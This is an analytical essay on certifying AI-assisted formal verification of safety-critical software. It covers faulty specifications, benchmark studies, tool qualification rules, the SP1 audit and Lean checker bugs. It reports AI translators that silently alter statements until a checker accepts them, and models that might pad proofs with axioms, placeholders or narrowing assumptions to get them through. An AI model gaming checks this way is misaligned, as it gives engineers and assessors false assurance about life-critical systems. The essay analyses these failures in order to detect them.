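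A train that always brakes at least stands still, but in a car the same gap in the specification would allow emergency braking on a motorway. Reversing the condition is worse, because code that never brakes satisfies the postcondition "if `brake` is true, then `speed > limit`".

The impossible precondition could arise if one engineer wrote the top speed in km/h and another, working in tenths of a km/h, added that the function runs only above 100 km/h. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the theorem covers no inputs and any code passes. The proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but establishes nothing useful. A prover that checks each call against the precondition would reveal the problem, but if the call comes from unproved code, the engineers get no warning.

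With the wrong sensor, when a train travels at 170 km/h under a limit of 160, the function receives a speed of 170, in km/h, and a limit of 1600, in tenths of a km/h. It leaves the brake off, and at that speed would do so under any limit of 17 km/h or more. The formula is the same as before, but one of its inputs is now in a different unit.

Software can find some of these mistakes. A solver can detect that no values satisfy a precondition, and the completeness check in DO-333 finds inputs for which the specification gives no output. But an AI system filling such a gap might add "otherwise, `brake = false`", which would make the specification complete but leave it wrong for a limit of zero. Checking the logic won't find the wrong unit unless the notation records units.

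### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

The studies closest to function contracts use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from programming competitions and asked them to write a precondition and a postcondition for each, but no program. They ran each specification on the official test cases and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and the other leading models got 51% to 58%. The wrong specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted incorrect outputs or rejected correct ones.

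Writing a correct program was often easier for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing a correct specification. Agarwal and colleagues found that it could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 contracts that had already passed the verifier together with their code. Of these, 23.6% failed on concrete cases, and 104 had a precondition that nothing satisfies or a postcondition that everything does. Only 42.3% passed every check, but that figure probably understates the contracts' quality. More than half of the flagged contracts failed only because the verifier could not prove them equivalent to a reference contract, and some of the references were faulty.

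Translating mathematics into Lean raises the same difficulty. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the two acceptance rates as 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

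Some AI systems also silently correct mistakes when translating mathematics into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, each paired with a version that has a planted error. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If a false step became a provable statement, the translator had changed its meaning.

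One faulty step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 45. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion can be proved from it. All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements, and those best at translating correct steps did this most often. The four general-purpose models did it much less. Cornish and colleagues point out that their test gives only a minimum for how often translation changes the meaning, because it misses changes that leave a true statement true or a false one false.

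This habit is particularly harmful in certification, because formalising an English requirement is a good chance to find errors in it. If the translator silently fixes an error, the reviewer never learns of it, and everyone else keeps working from the faulty English.

Feedback from the tools seems to encourage unfaithful translations. In *LeanSide* (2026), which translates students' proofs, experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully translated, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. A common cause was that Lean rejected the literal translation, for example because a student had multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system kept editing until Lean accepted the result. Zhang and colleagues found that Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed their test of faithfulness. Repeated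 attempts can change the theorem when a model is writing it, though they are harmless when the model is writing only the proof.

Real systems are harder to describe than competition problems. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can read the code of working software and write a model of it in TLA⁺, a specification language used by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, the resulting models scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database etcd keeps its copies consistent, it returned essentially the model from a well-known paper on the algorithm. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. The same could happen with a supplier's brake controller that resembles a textbook design but isn't identical to it.

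Most of these models are now old, and newer ones appear to do much better. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A judge rejected 54 of the two models' translations, but a closer review by two other AI reviewers, one of them Opus 5.5 itself, found only four real errors among them. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. No comparable test of these models on avionics or rail requirements has appeared.

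Airbus's three products had 3,315 C functions, so even if only one contract in a hundred were wrong, about 33 functions would have valid proofs that they meet a wrong specification.

### An expert specification that was wrong

People make such mistakes too. Cryspen, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote a formal specification of an encryption method called ML-KEM. A US standard, FIPS 203, defines the method exactly, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports that the specification departed from the standard in two places, although the program was right in both.

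One of them is a rounding rule. ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space. To expand a number x of d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor before a division that discards the remainder has that effect:

```
Standard:        (3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
Specification:   (3329 × x + 1664) / 2^d
```

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. With d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The other error was a missing conversion step in encryption.

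Correct code cannot satisfy a wrong specification of this kind, so an attempt to finish the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. Nobody noticed because Cryspen's build accepted that part without checking it, while the documentation listed it as verified. The proof would have caught the mistake only because programmers had written the code from the standard. If an AI system had generated the code from the faulty specification, the proof would have succeeded.

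Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It claims that the two formulas disagree on every input at all five settings it lists, which is slightly too strong. They disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero, so a tester who tried only zero at that setting would have missed the error.

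### Reading the theorem and its assumptions

An assessor can leave a million lines of proof to the proof checker, but a person needs to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and every assumption it relies on.

The assessor should first confirm that the theorem is the one the supplier describes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 open mathematical problems, and it withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, 2026). Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. In about 38 of these, the code "does not even state, let alone prove" the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

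A reader who sees a paper and a file that Lean accepts will naturally assume that the file proves the paper's main theorems. OpenAI never claimed that its code did this, so this was not deception. A supplier could unintentionally mislead an assessor in the same way, by submitting a requirement with a valid proof of only part of it.

Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. In Lean's main library, the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix. Zhang and colleagues found that this convention had turned a true textbook statement into a false one. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero. In a proof about the wheel slip formula from the automotive section, a stationary car would therefore have zero slip, but the same division might crash the program on the car's processor.

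The order of words such as "every" and "some" can also change what a specification means. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how swapping them turns a substantial theorem about the maximum of a function into a trivial one. A brake requirement might say that there is some time limit within which the brake responds to every case of speeding. With the order swapped, it says that for every case of speeding there is some time limit within which the brake responds, so a brake that takes a second today and an hour tomorrow would satisfy it.

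Finally, the assessor lists every statement the proof assumes and reruns the checker with every part switched on, which would have revealed the gap in libcrux. Tool qualification deals with flaws in the checker itself.

### Showing that the preconditions can be met

The supplier can rule out an impossible precondition by giving one set of values that satisfies it, such as a speed of 1500 and a limit of 1600 for the brake function.

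A precondition that some inputs satisfy can still exclude the situations that matter. The assessor should therefore ask for an example input that satisfies the precondition in each operating condition: a train standing still, one approaching a stop signal, one at top speed, and one whose wheels are sliding. If the supplier has recordings from real vehicles, software can check the precondition against all of them. If 40 of a million recorded inputs violate it, the proof guarantees nothing for those 40, and someone has to find out what the software did.

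### Running the specification on known cases

A specification can be tested much like a program. An engineer gives it inputs and an output, and a tool works out whether it allows that combination. Agarwal and colleagues used four kinds of case: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. For the brake function, they might look like this:

| Case | A good specification | Mistake it exposes |
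|---|---|---|
| Speed 1500, limit 1600, brake off | allows it | Too strict a postcondition |
| Speed 1500, limit 1600, brake on | forbids it | Missing second line |
| Speed 50, limit 0, brake off | forbids it | Missing case for stop signals |
| Speed 7000, limit 1600 | excludes the input | Missing range for the sensor |
| Values recorded on a train at 170 km/h under a limit of 160, brake off | forbids it | Wrong unit |

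Ordinary test suites contain mostly right answers, so it is easy to neglect the cases that a specification should forbid. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 57.8% to 76.6%.

Each forbidden case should break only one rule. Wang and colleagues weakened the postconditions of correct Verus contracts in 415 ways, and their cases exposed 334 of the changes. In one task, they deleted the rule that a number must be positive. The cases did not expose this deletion because every invalid input among them also broke another rule, so the contract still rejected it.

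The recorded values in the last row of the table matter because they come from outside the project's documents. An engineer who invents a speed for a test will probably use the unit in the specification, and then the test will not reveal the mistake.

### Planting faults in the code

In the next check, engineers deliberately introduce a fault into the code and see whether the code still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification permits that fault.

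Take the correct line, `brake = (speed > limit);`, and make ten altered versions:

- Replace `>` with `>=`, `<`, `==` or `!=`, which gives four versions.
- Always brake, or never brake.
- Compare the speed with `limit + 10` or with `limit − 10`.
- Divide both numbers by 10 before comparing them.
- Write `speed >= limit + 1`.

The last version is harmless, because for whole numbers it does the same as the original. No specification can or should reject it, which leaves nine real faults. The different versions of the specification catch these:

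| Specification | Faults caught, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 9 |
| Second line left out | 5 |
| Impossible precondition | 0 |
| No demand to brake when the limit is zero | 9 |
| Wrong unit | 9 |

Without its second line, the specification fails to rule out `>=`, `!=`, `limit − 10` and constant braking. All four make the train brake when it shouldn't, so the engineer can see at once what is missing. With the impossible precondition, the specification rules out none of the faulty versions, which is a clear sign that the proof is vacuous.

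But two wrong specifications have perfect scores. None of the nine faults specifically concerned stop signals, so none revealed the missing case, though a fault that ignores limits of zero would have. The engineers could not discover the wrong unit by planting more faults, because the mistake is in how the specification relates to the sensor.

In a larger program, a tool might plant 200 faults, of which the specification catches 188. An engineer examines the other 12 and finds that eight are harmless. Excluding those eight, the score is 188 out of 192, or about 98%. The four remaining faults deserve more attention than the score, because each is something the software could do wrong without violating its specification.

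A long AI-written proof often breaks when the code changes, even if the change is harmless, so a broken proof doesn't show that the specification forbids the change. The assessor should count a fault as caught only if the tool finds an input for which the faulty code violates the specification.

### Comparing specifications written independently

Two teams can also write specifications from the same English requirement without seeing each other's work. A prover then checks whether each specification implies the other. If it can't prove both implications, engineers look for a behaviour that one specification allows and the other forbids.

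The search for the lowest speed limit in the previous section shows how this helps. Its postcondition was that `m` is no greater than any of the limits. A second team might add that `m` must equal one of them. The prover would find that `m = 0` satisfies only the original version, and a train with a speed limit of zero would never move. The code was correct, but a faulty replacement could have met the same specification.

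Wang and colleagues found this omission in one of their benchmark's reference contracts. Eleven AI-written contracts, from five models, all included the missing condition, and a simple comparison with the reference would have marked all eleven as wrong. Reviewers then examined 61 suspicious-looking reference contracts and found likely defects in 36. When two specifications differ, a person has to check the requirement to decide which is right.

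Having two teams each write the whole specification is expensive, so a supplier would probably do it only for the requirements whose failure could kill someone. Comparing the two versions also can't reveal a mistake in the English requirement, because both versions would contain it.

### Tracing each clause to a hazard

To find mistakes in the English, the assessor has to check it against the safety analysis. Every hazard should lead to at least one clause of the specification, and every clause should have a hazard or some other reason behind it. The brake function must brake because speeding is a hazard, and it must not brake unnecessarily because emergency braking can injure people. No clause covers wheels that slide and make the sensor report too low a speed, so something outside this function must deal with them.

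Reviewers can do the same within a sentence. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) links phrases of an informal statement to the matching parts of the formal one and labels each link as faithful or not. A phrase without a link points to something the formal version has dropped.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what a gap in the requirements can cost. Its flight control software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. In simplified form, the requirement was:

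```
if angle > threshold, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off,
then push the nose down
```

MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. On flights in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor reading was far too high. The software pushed the nose down and did so again after the pilots corrected it, as its requirements specified. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died. A proof that the code met its requirements would have been valid on both flights.

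The requirements failed to prevent a false reading from making the software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's later version compares two sensors, does not act if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

Tracing would have helped only if the safety analysis had rated the hazard as severe enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had considered unintended activation but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Boeing had rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. An assessor should therefore check the assumptions behind a hazard's rating, as well as whether a clause addresses the hazard.

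### When one model writes everything

The specification, the code and the proof carry different risks, although having one AI system write all three seems to defeat the independent checking that DO-178C requires at level A.

Independent authorship matters most for the specification. It matters less than usual for the code, because the proof ties the code to the specification, and the proof itself doesn't need an independent author, because the checker examines every step. But if a model misreads "above the limit" as "at or above the limit", it will write the same error into both the contract and the code, and the checker will accept the proof.

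The strongest protection is to settle the specification before anyone writes the code or the proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust the statement to suit the proof. A supplier can do the same by having people approve the specification and then denying the model permission to edit it.

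A supplier might instead propose having a second AI system review the specification. The evidence for this is mixed. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge specifications it had written itself, it passed 49 of the 191 wrong ones. Models from different companies make overlapping mistakes, which limits the benefit of using one to check another. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted almost 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Models also tend to give a verdict when they should ask for more information. When Feng and colleagues withheld context needed to judge some statements, GPT-6 Astra recognised only 28.2% of these cases as undecidable.

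Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with three human reviewers on 69 difficult translations. Where two of the people agreed, the AI review matched them at least as often as the third person did. This is a good reason to add AI reviewers, which can read every contract without tiring. It is a weaker reason to replace human reviewers, because the study used textbook statements, and a reviewer of train software has to know things about the train that the documents may not mention.

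### Whether tests inherit the same mistake

A supporter of proofs can object that tests have the same weakness. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, so if a requirement is wrong, the expected result is wrong too, and software that matches it passes. Tests written from the MCAS requirement would also have passed. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors found in service tend to be in the requirements, which supports the objection because all of that software had been extensively tested.

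The objection is largely right for unit tests. If an engineer calculates the expected output from a low-level requirement, the test can't show that the requirement is wrong. A proof against the same requirement covers more cases, but it can't show that either.

Tests are more useful when the expected result comes from a source other than the specification being checked. The common-sense test in the first section, that the brake stays off below the limit, would have exposed code that always brakes, which the specification then allowed. Running the specification on the official ML-KEM test values, which come from the standard rather than from Cryspen, would have exposed the rounding error.

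Concrete results are also easier for people to judge. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that a person can easily confirm a bug report, but the definitions behind a proof are hard to check. A train driver who might not notice a missing condition in a formula can see that a train has run past a stop signal.

Tests on real equipment can reveal facts that nobody wrote down. Testers would discover that a sensor reports speed in whole km/h the first time a train exceeded a limit on a test track. But they have to choose the right situation to test. The safety board found that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS moved the nose down but didn't simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots never faced the alarms that such a failure also sets off. Simulating the failure and all its alarms could have shown that the assumption about pilots was wrong, even though the software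 met its requirements.

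## Deciding which tools must be qualified when an AI writes the proof

Even when the specification is correct, an error in the software that processed the proof can make the result unreliable. Before a proof reaches the assessor, a model writes it, a translator may turn the code into mathematics, and a checker accepts the result. The avionics, rail and automotive standards all require evidence that such tools are reliable. Producing that evidence for a large language model would be very hard, but it is usually unnecessary if the model writes only the proof.

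### The avionics rule

Developers can qualify a tool instead of systematically verifying its output, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*.

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts tools by what an error in them could do. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
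- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the developer uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the developer claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding. The FAA sets out the combinations:

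| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330, the companion standard on tools, defines the work required at each level. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5. At TQL-5 the developer treats the tool as a black box, writing down what the project needs from it and testing that it meets those needs. At TQL-4 the developer must also look inside the tool. According to Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), TQL-4 calls for requirements that describe every function of the tool, some detail about its architecture, and evidence that the tool meets those requirements.

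A tool that proves code correct so that the developer can drop tests falls under criterion 2, as in Pothon's example, because DO-178C uses several successive checks to catch errors, and removing one means relying more on the others. At levels A and B, the tool therefore has to be qualified at TQL-4. If its maker can't supply the documents for that, the project can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for checking the source code, but it then has to keep the tests and loses most of the saving.

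A supplier might argue for criterion 3 instead, because DO-333 lets a proof satisfy an objective for the executable code directly. On that view, the proof does the same job as the test rather than justifying its omission. Pothon's reading is stricter, and a supplier would be wise to plan for it.

### The rail and automotive rules

Boulanger, an assessor at the French rail certification company Certifer, says tool qualification spread from the avionics standard to IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, and from there to the 2011 edition of EN 50128 and to ISO 26262.

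The rail standard has three tool classes. T1 tools, such as a text editor for documents, produce nothing that can affect the executable code. T2 tools help with testing or verification, so they can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. For T2 and T3 tools, the supplier must identify how the tool could fail and how the project will avoid or handle those failures. For T3 tools, the supplier also needs evidence either that the output is correct or that the project detects failures in the output.

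ISO 26262 asks two questions about each use of a tool. Could a malfunction introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one? If not, the tool impact is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. How likely is the project to prevent or detect the tool's mistakes? The answer is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
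|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers several qualification methods, and for ASIL D it most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

The industries also differ in whether a tool's qualification carries over from one project to another. *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330* reports that the rail and automotive standards often accept tools that a body such as TÜV SÜD has certified in advance. In avionics, each project has to claim the qualification for itself, although it can reuse a vendor's evidence.

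### Why a proof writer may need no qualification

None of these standards was written with AI-written proofs in mind, but they lead to the same conclusion:

1. A tool needs qualification when the project relies on its output without checking it.
2. A model that searches for proofs produces a proof file, which never runs on the aircraft, train or car.
3. The checker examines every step of that file and rejects it if any step is invalid.
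4. The project therefore relies on the checker's verdict and never on the model.
5. So the checker needs qualification, and the model does not.

The faulty brake function divided both speeds by 10 before comparing them. No valid proof exists that this function is correct, so a sound checker will reject any proof the model writes for it. Even if a model's proofs are wrong 99 times out of 100, the one that the checker accepts is as reliable as a proof from a model that never errs.

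The wording of DO-178C supports this. For a tool that can only miss errors, FAS says that no qualification is necessary if someone independently verifies the output, including the activity that the tool replaced. DO-330 also discusses using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one, and Pothon lists four things to consider. They suit a model and a checker fairly well:

| Consideration | For a model and a proof checker |
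|---|---|
| Does the checking tool cover every objective that applies to the output? | It covers the validity of the proof, but not whether the theorem is the right one |
| Is the checking tool set up correctly? | The assessor needs its version and settings |
| Could one mistake affect both tools? | Unlikely, unless the same model also helped to write the checker |
| Could the unqualified tool interfere with the checking tool? | Yes, if a proof file can run code while the checker reads it |

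The last row turns out to matter for Lean, whose proof files can contain programs.

Under ISO 26262, the AI that writes the proof is rated TI2 for impact, because a false proof could hide a fault. But the checker detects false proofs, so the project can claim TD1 and therefore TCL1, which requires no qualification. *Efficient and Trustworthy Tool Qualification for Model-Based Testing Tools* makes a similar case for a program that generates tests, where replaying each test against the design model reveals the generator's errors. In rail, the AI would be a T2 tool, and the supplier would name the checker as the measure that handles its failures. The supplier still has to write this justification, even when the tool needs no qualification.

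### One submission, tool by tool

The conclusion changes if the model does anything besides writing proofs. Suppose a supplier used a model for four jobs on software submitted at the highest integrity level. No public ruling covers such a submission, so the classifications below follow only from the wording of the standards.

| Tool | Possible error | What could catch it | DO-178C, level A | Rail | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
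|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as proof writer | Invalid proof | The checker | No qualification | T2 | TCL1 |
| Model as specification writer | Wrong requirement | Human review and known cases | None if people review every clause, otherwise TQL-1 | T3 | Depends on the review |
| Model as translator from code to mathematics | Proof about a different program | Nothing in the proof | TQL-4, unless someone verifies each translation | T2 | TCL3 |
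| Model as code generator | Faulty code | The proof, reviews and remaining tests | None if these cover every objective, otherwise TQL-1 | T3 | TCL1 if they would catch almost any error |
| Proof checker | Accepting an invalid proof | A second checker | TQL-4 | T2 | TCL3, or TCL1 with a good second checker |
| Compiler | Wrong machine code | Tests, or a proof about the machine code | None while these verify its output, otherwise TQL-1 | T3 | Depends on the tests |

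FAS counts both requirements and source code as outputs of criterion 1 tools, so a model that writes requirements nobody reviews would need TQL-1. A language model can't meet that level, because nobody can write requirements for all its behaviour or trace its weights to them. If programmers work from the English requirement and use the formal specification only for the proof, a wrong specification can hide a fault but not cause one. Criterion 2 would then fit better, but the TQL-4 it would require is hardly more achievable. People therefore have to check the specification, especially since models often get specifications wrong.

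The translator is easier to overlook. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026), conventional programs called Aeneas and Hax translate cryptographic Rust code into Lean, AI systems write proofs about the translation, and Lean's core rechecks every proof. The paper points out that the AI systems can't make this process unsound but the translators can, because Lean checks proofs about the translation, not the original Rust code. Other researchers had found that Hax's translation of some code patterns behaves differently from the original. Klaus and colleagues kept to simple functions with bounded loops, for which they considered the translation reliable.

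A supplier could qualify a conventional translator, or avoid needing one by starting from machine code, as the xv6 proof and the 123 library proofs do. Those proofs rely on a model of the processor instead of a translation from C. A supplier that used a language model to translate the code would have to verify each translation separately. Comparing the outputs of the original and the translation would help, but only for the inputs tested.

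Pothon adds that checking the output of an unqualified code generator makes the source code acceptable, but doesn't entitle the developer to reduce testing. A developer who wants to drop unit tests must justify this with the proof and the qualified checker. Timing, stack use and coding rules need separate evidence.

Compilers seem easier to deal with, since projects normally leave them unqualified. FAS explains that testing the application verifies the compiler's output. A project that replaces those tests with a proof about source code weakens the reason for trusting its compiler.

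### Small checkers and large solvers

So far the checker has been a small, separate program, which describes Rocq and Lean well. Each has a core, called a kernel, that applies a fixed set of logical rules. If a proof contains the statements "if the train is speeding, then the brake is on" and "the train is speeding", one rule lets the kernel accept "the brake is on". A million-line proof consists of many such steps, and the kernel can check them without any information about how they were found.

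SPARK, Frama-C and Dafny usually work differently. They turn the code and its contract into logical formulas and send these to automatic solvers such as Z3 and cvc5. For the faulty brake function, a solver would look for values that satisfy:

```
speed > limit  and  not (speed / 10 > limit / 10)
```

A correct solver finds 1605 and 1600, so the proof fails. But if a bug in how it handles division made the solver miss this pair and report that no such values exist, the tool would declare the code proved. The solver normally returns only its answer, so there would be no steps to recheck. The project therefore has to trust the solver and the program that generated the formulas, both much larger than a kernel.

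The argument for leaving a language model unqualified still holds when it writes SPARK annotations, because SPARK's prover checks them, but the tool to qualify is bigger. Size alone doesn't prevent qualification; AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* advertises kits that supply DO-330 evidence for its large analysis tools. Size makes little difference to the paperwork at TQL-5, where the project tests the tool from outside, but matters much more at TQL-4, where someone has to describe every function of the tool.

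Using several solvers can raise or lower the risk of accepting a false formula. Tools often accept a formula as soon as any one solver proves it. If each of three solvers wrongly accepts one false formula in a million, this policy wrongly accepts about three in a million. Requiring two solvers to agree would reduce the rate to about three in a trillion if their errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the reduction would probably be smaller. The stricter policy would also lose some valid proofs, because some formulas can be proved by only one solver.

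*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a checker that can use six solvers and integrates closely with AI models. The paper lists compliance with safety standards as an open challenge, so even a mature tool of this type needs more work before an assessor could rely on it.

### NASA's study of proof certificates

NASA looked for a way to use powerful search tools without qualifying them. Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa did the work from 2014 to 2016, with encouragement from the FAA, and published *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* in 2017. They tried two approaches with Kind 2, an open-source model checker. The first was to prepare a complete qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The second was to have Kind 2 produce a proof certificate, a record of why its answer is correct, and to qualify only the program that checks the certificate.

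The interlocking proof from the rail section shows why a certificate helps. A tool may need a long search to find the extra condition that rules out unreachable states. Once the tool has written that condition down, a checker needs to confirm only that it holds at the start, still holds after every step and excludes conflicting routes. Each of these claims is a formula, so the certificate must also include a step-by-step proof of each one, or the checker would need a large solver of its own.

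The study concluded that this approach was feasible, but it was a simulation, so no authority had to accept the result. A certificate also applies only to the mathematical model that the tool analysed, so the translation into that model must still be trusted. In a companion study, Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt simulated the qualification of two more tools and looked at ways to reduce risk when several such tools feed into each other.

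Before language models could write proofs, projects had already divided the work between an untrusted tool that searches for a proof and a trusted tool that checks it. *Software Certification for Temporal Properties With Affordable Tool Qualification*, a 2005 paper in NASA's archive, warned that qualification would be expensive if the trusted tools included a model checker. A supplier can therefore present an AI proof writer as a new case of an existing approach, which an assessor may find easier to accept than a proposal to trust AI.

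### The SP1 audit

Qualifying the checker settles whether the proofs are valid, but not whether the supplier has proved everything it claims. An audit from the Ethereum Foundation shows how far claims can exceed what has been proved.

SP1 Hypercube runs programs and produces short cryptographic evidence that they ran correctly, so that others needn't run them again. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 of the RISC-V processor instructions that SP1 supports. In May 2026, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them. The other 11 had these problems:

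| Instructions | Problem | Would a list of axioms reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six that load data from memory | The proofs depend on unfinished steps | Yes |
| Four of those six | The specification also describes loading one byte instead of two or four | No |
| LD, LUI and AUIPC | No theorem exists | No |
| SLTI | Two assumptions contradict each other | No |
| JALR | An assumption excludes valid inputs | No |

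Lean accepts a file with `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but gives a warning, so that authors can finish other parts first. For SLTI, someone had copied an assumption from a neighbouring instruction. The theorem's assumptions then required the same number to be both 0 and 1, which made the proof vacuous. Once the auditors removed the copied assumption, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 itself was correct.

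SP1 had a real bug in its handling of JALR, an instruction that adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 1001, the program should continue at 1000. SP1 left out the rounding and required the raw sum to be divisible by 4, so it would fail in this case. The theorem also assumed that the raw sum was divisible by 4, so it did not cover such cases. Gunton notes that the bug was outside the scope of the verification project, which did not try to show that SP1 can handle every valid program. An official suite of 64 tests exposed it, and Succinct fixed it in the next release.

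The proofs also relied on four axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. One is that an optional memory protection feature is switched off. This is harmless if true, but Succinct and Nethermind's proofs would not apply to a customer who turned the feature on. A false axiom would be worse, because it can contradict the rest of the mathematics, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

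None of this required dishonesty. Succinct had listed many of its assumptions, though Gunton considers parts of the announcement significantly misleading. A model pushed to finish a proof can also add an axiom, leave a `sorry` in an obscure file or exclude the difficult inputs by assumption, and Lean's kernel would correctly accept the result in each case.

The audit also suggests how assessors could use AI. After the JALR bug was discovered, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem, its goal and its assumptions, and judge whether each was reasonable. The agent found the SLTI contradiction and the wrong load sizes, which a manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed. An assessor can use such an agent without qualifying it if people confirm what it finds and nobody treats a lack of findings as evidence that the proof has no problems.

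### Bugs in the checker itself

Within six days in July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make its kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean (2026) 4.32.1, released on 22 July, that bug could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such programs could already get false theorems accepted in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger for anyone who checked proofs in isolation.

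The other bug was more serious. Lean lets users define data types in terms of each other, and the kernel skipped a check for one unusual combination. According to the notes for Lean (2026) 4.32.2, released on 28 July, Ramana Kumar discovered that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, even with the recommended protections against dishonest proofs in place.

The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar built a single false proof that passed both checkers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* says that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Kumar's was reported. Nanoda would therefore have caught the false proof only if the user was running an up-to-date version.

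In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean displaying check marks beside an absurdly short proof of that theorem. The kernel was sound, but a function that cuts up strings of text had a bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A check mark can therefore depend on more software than the kernel. Programs written in Lean also depend on its run-time library, where *Who Watches the Watchers* reports a memory bug that the proofs about those programs did not cover.

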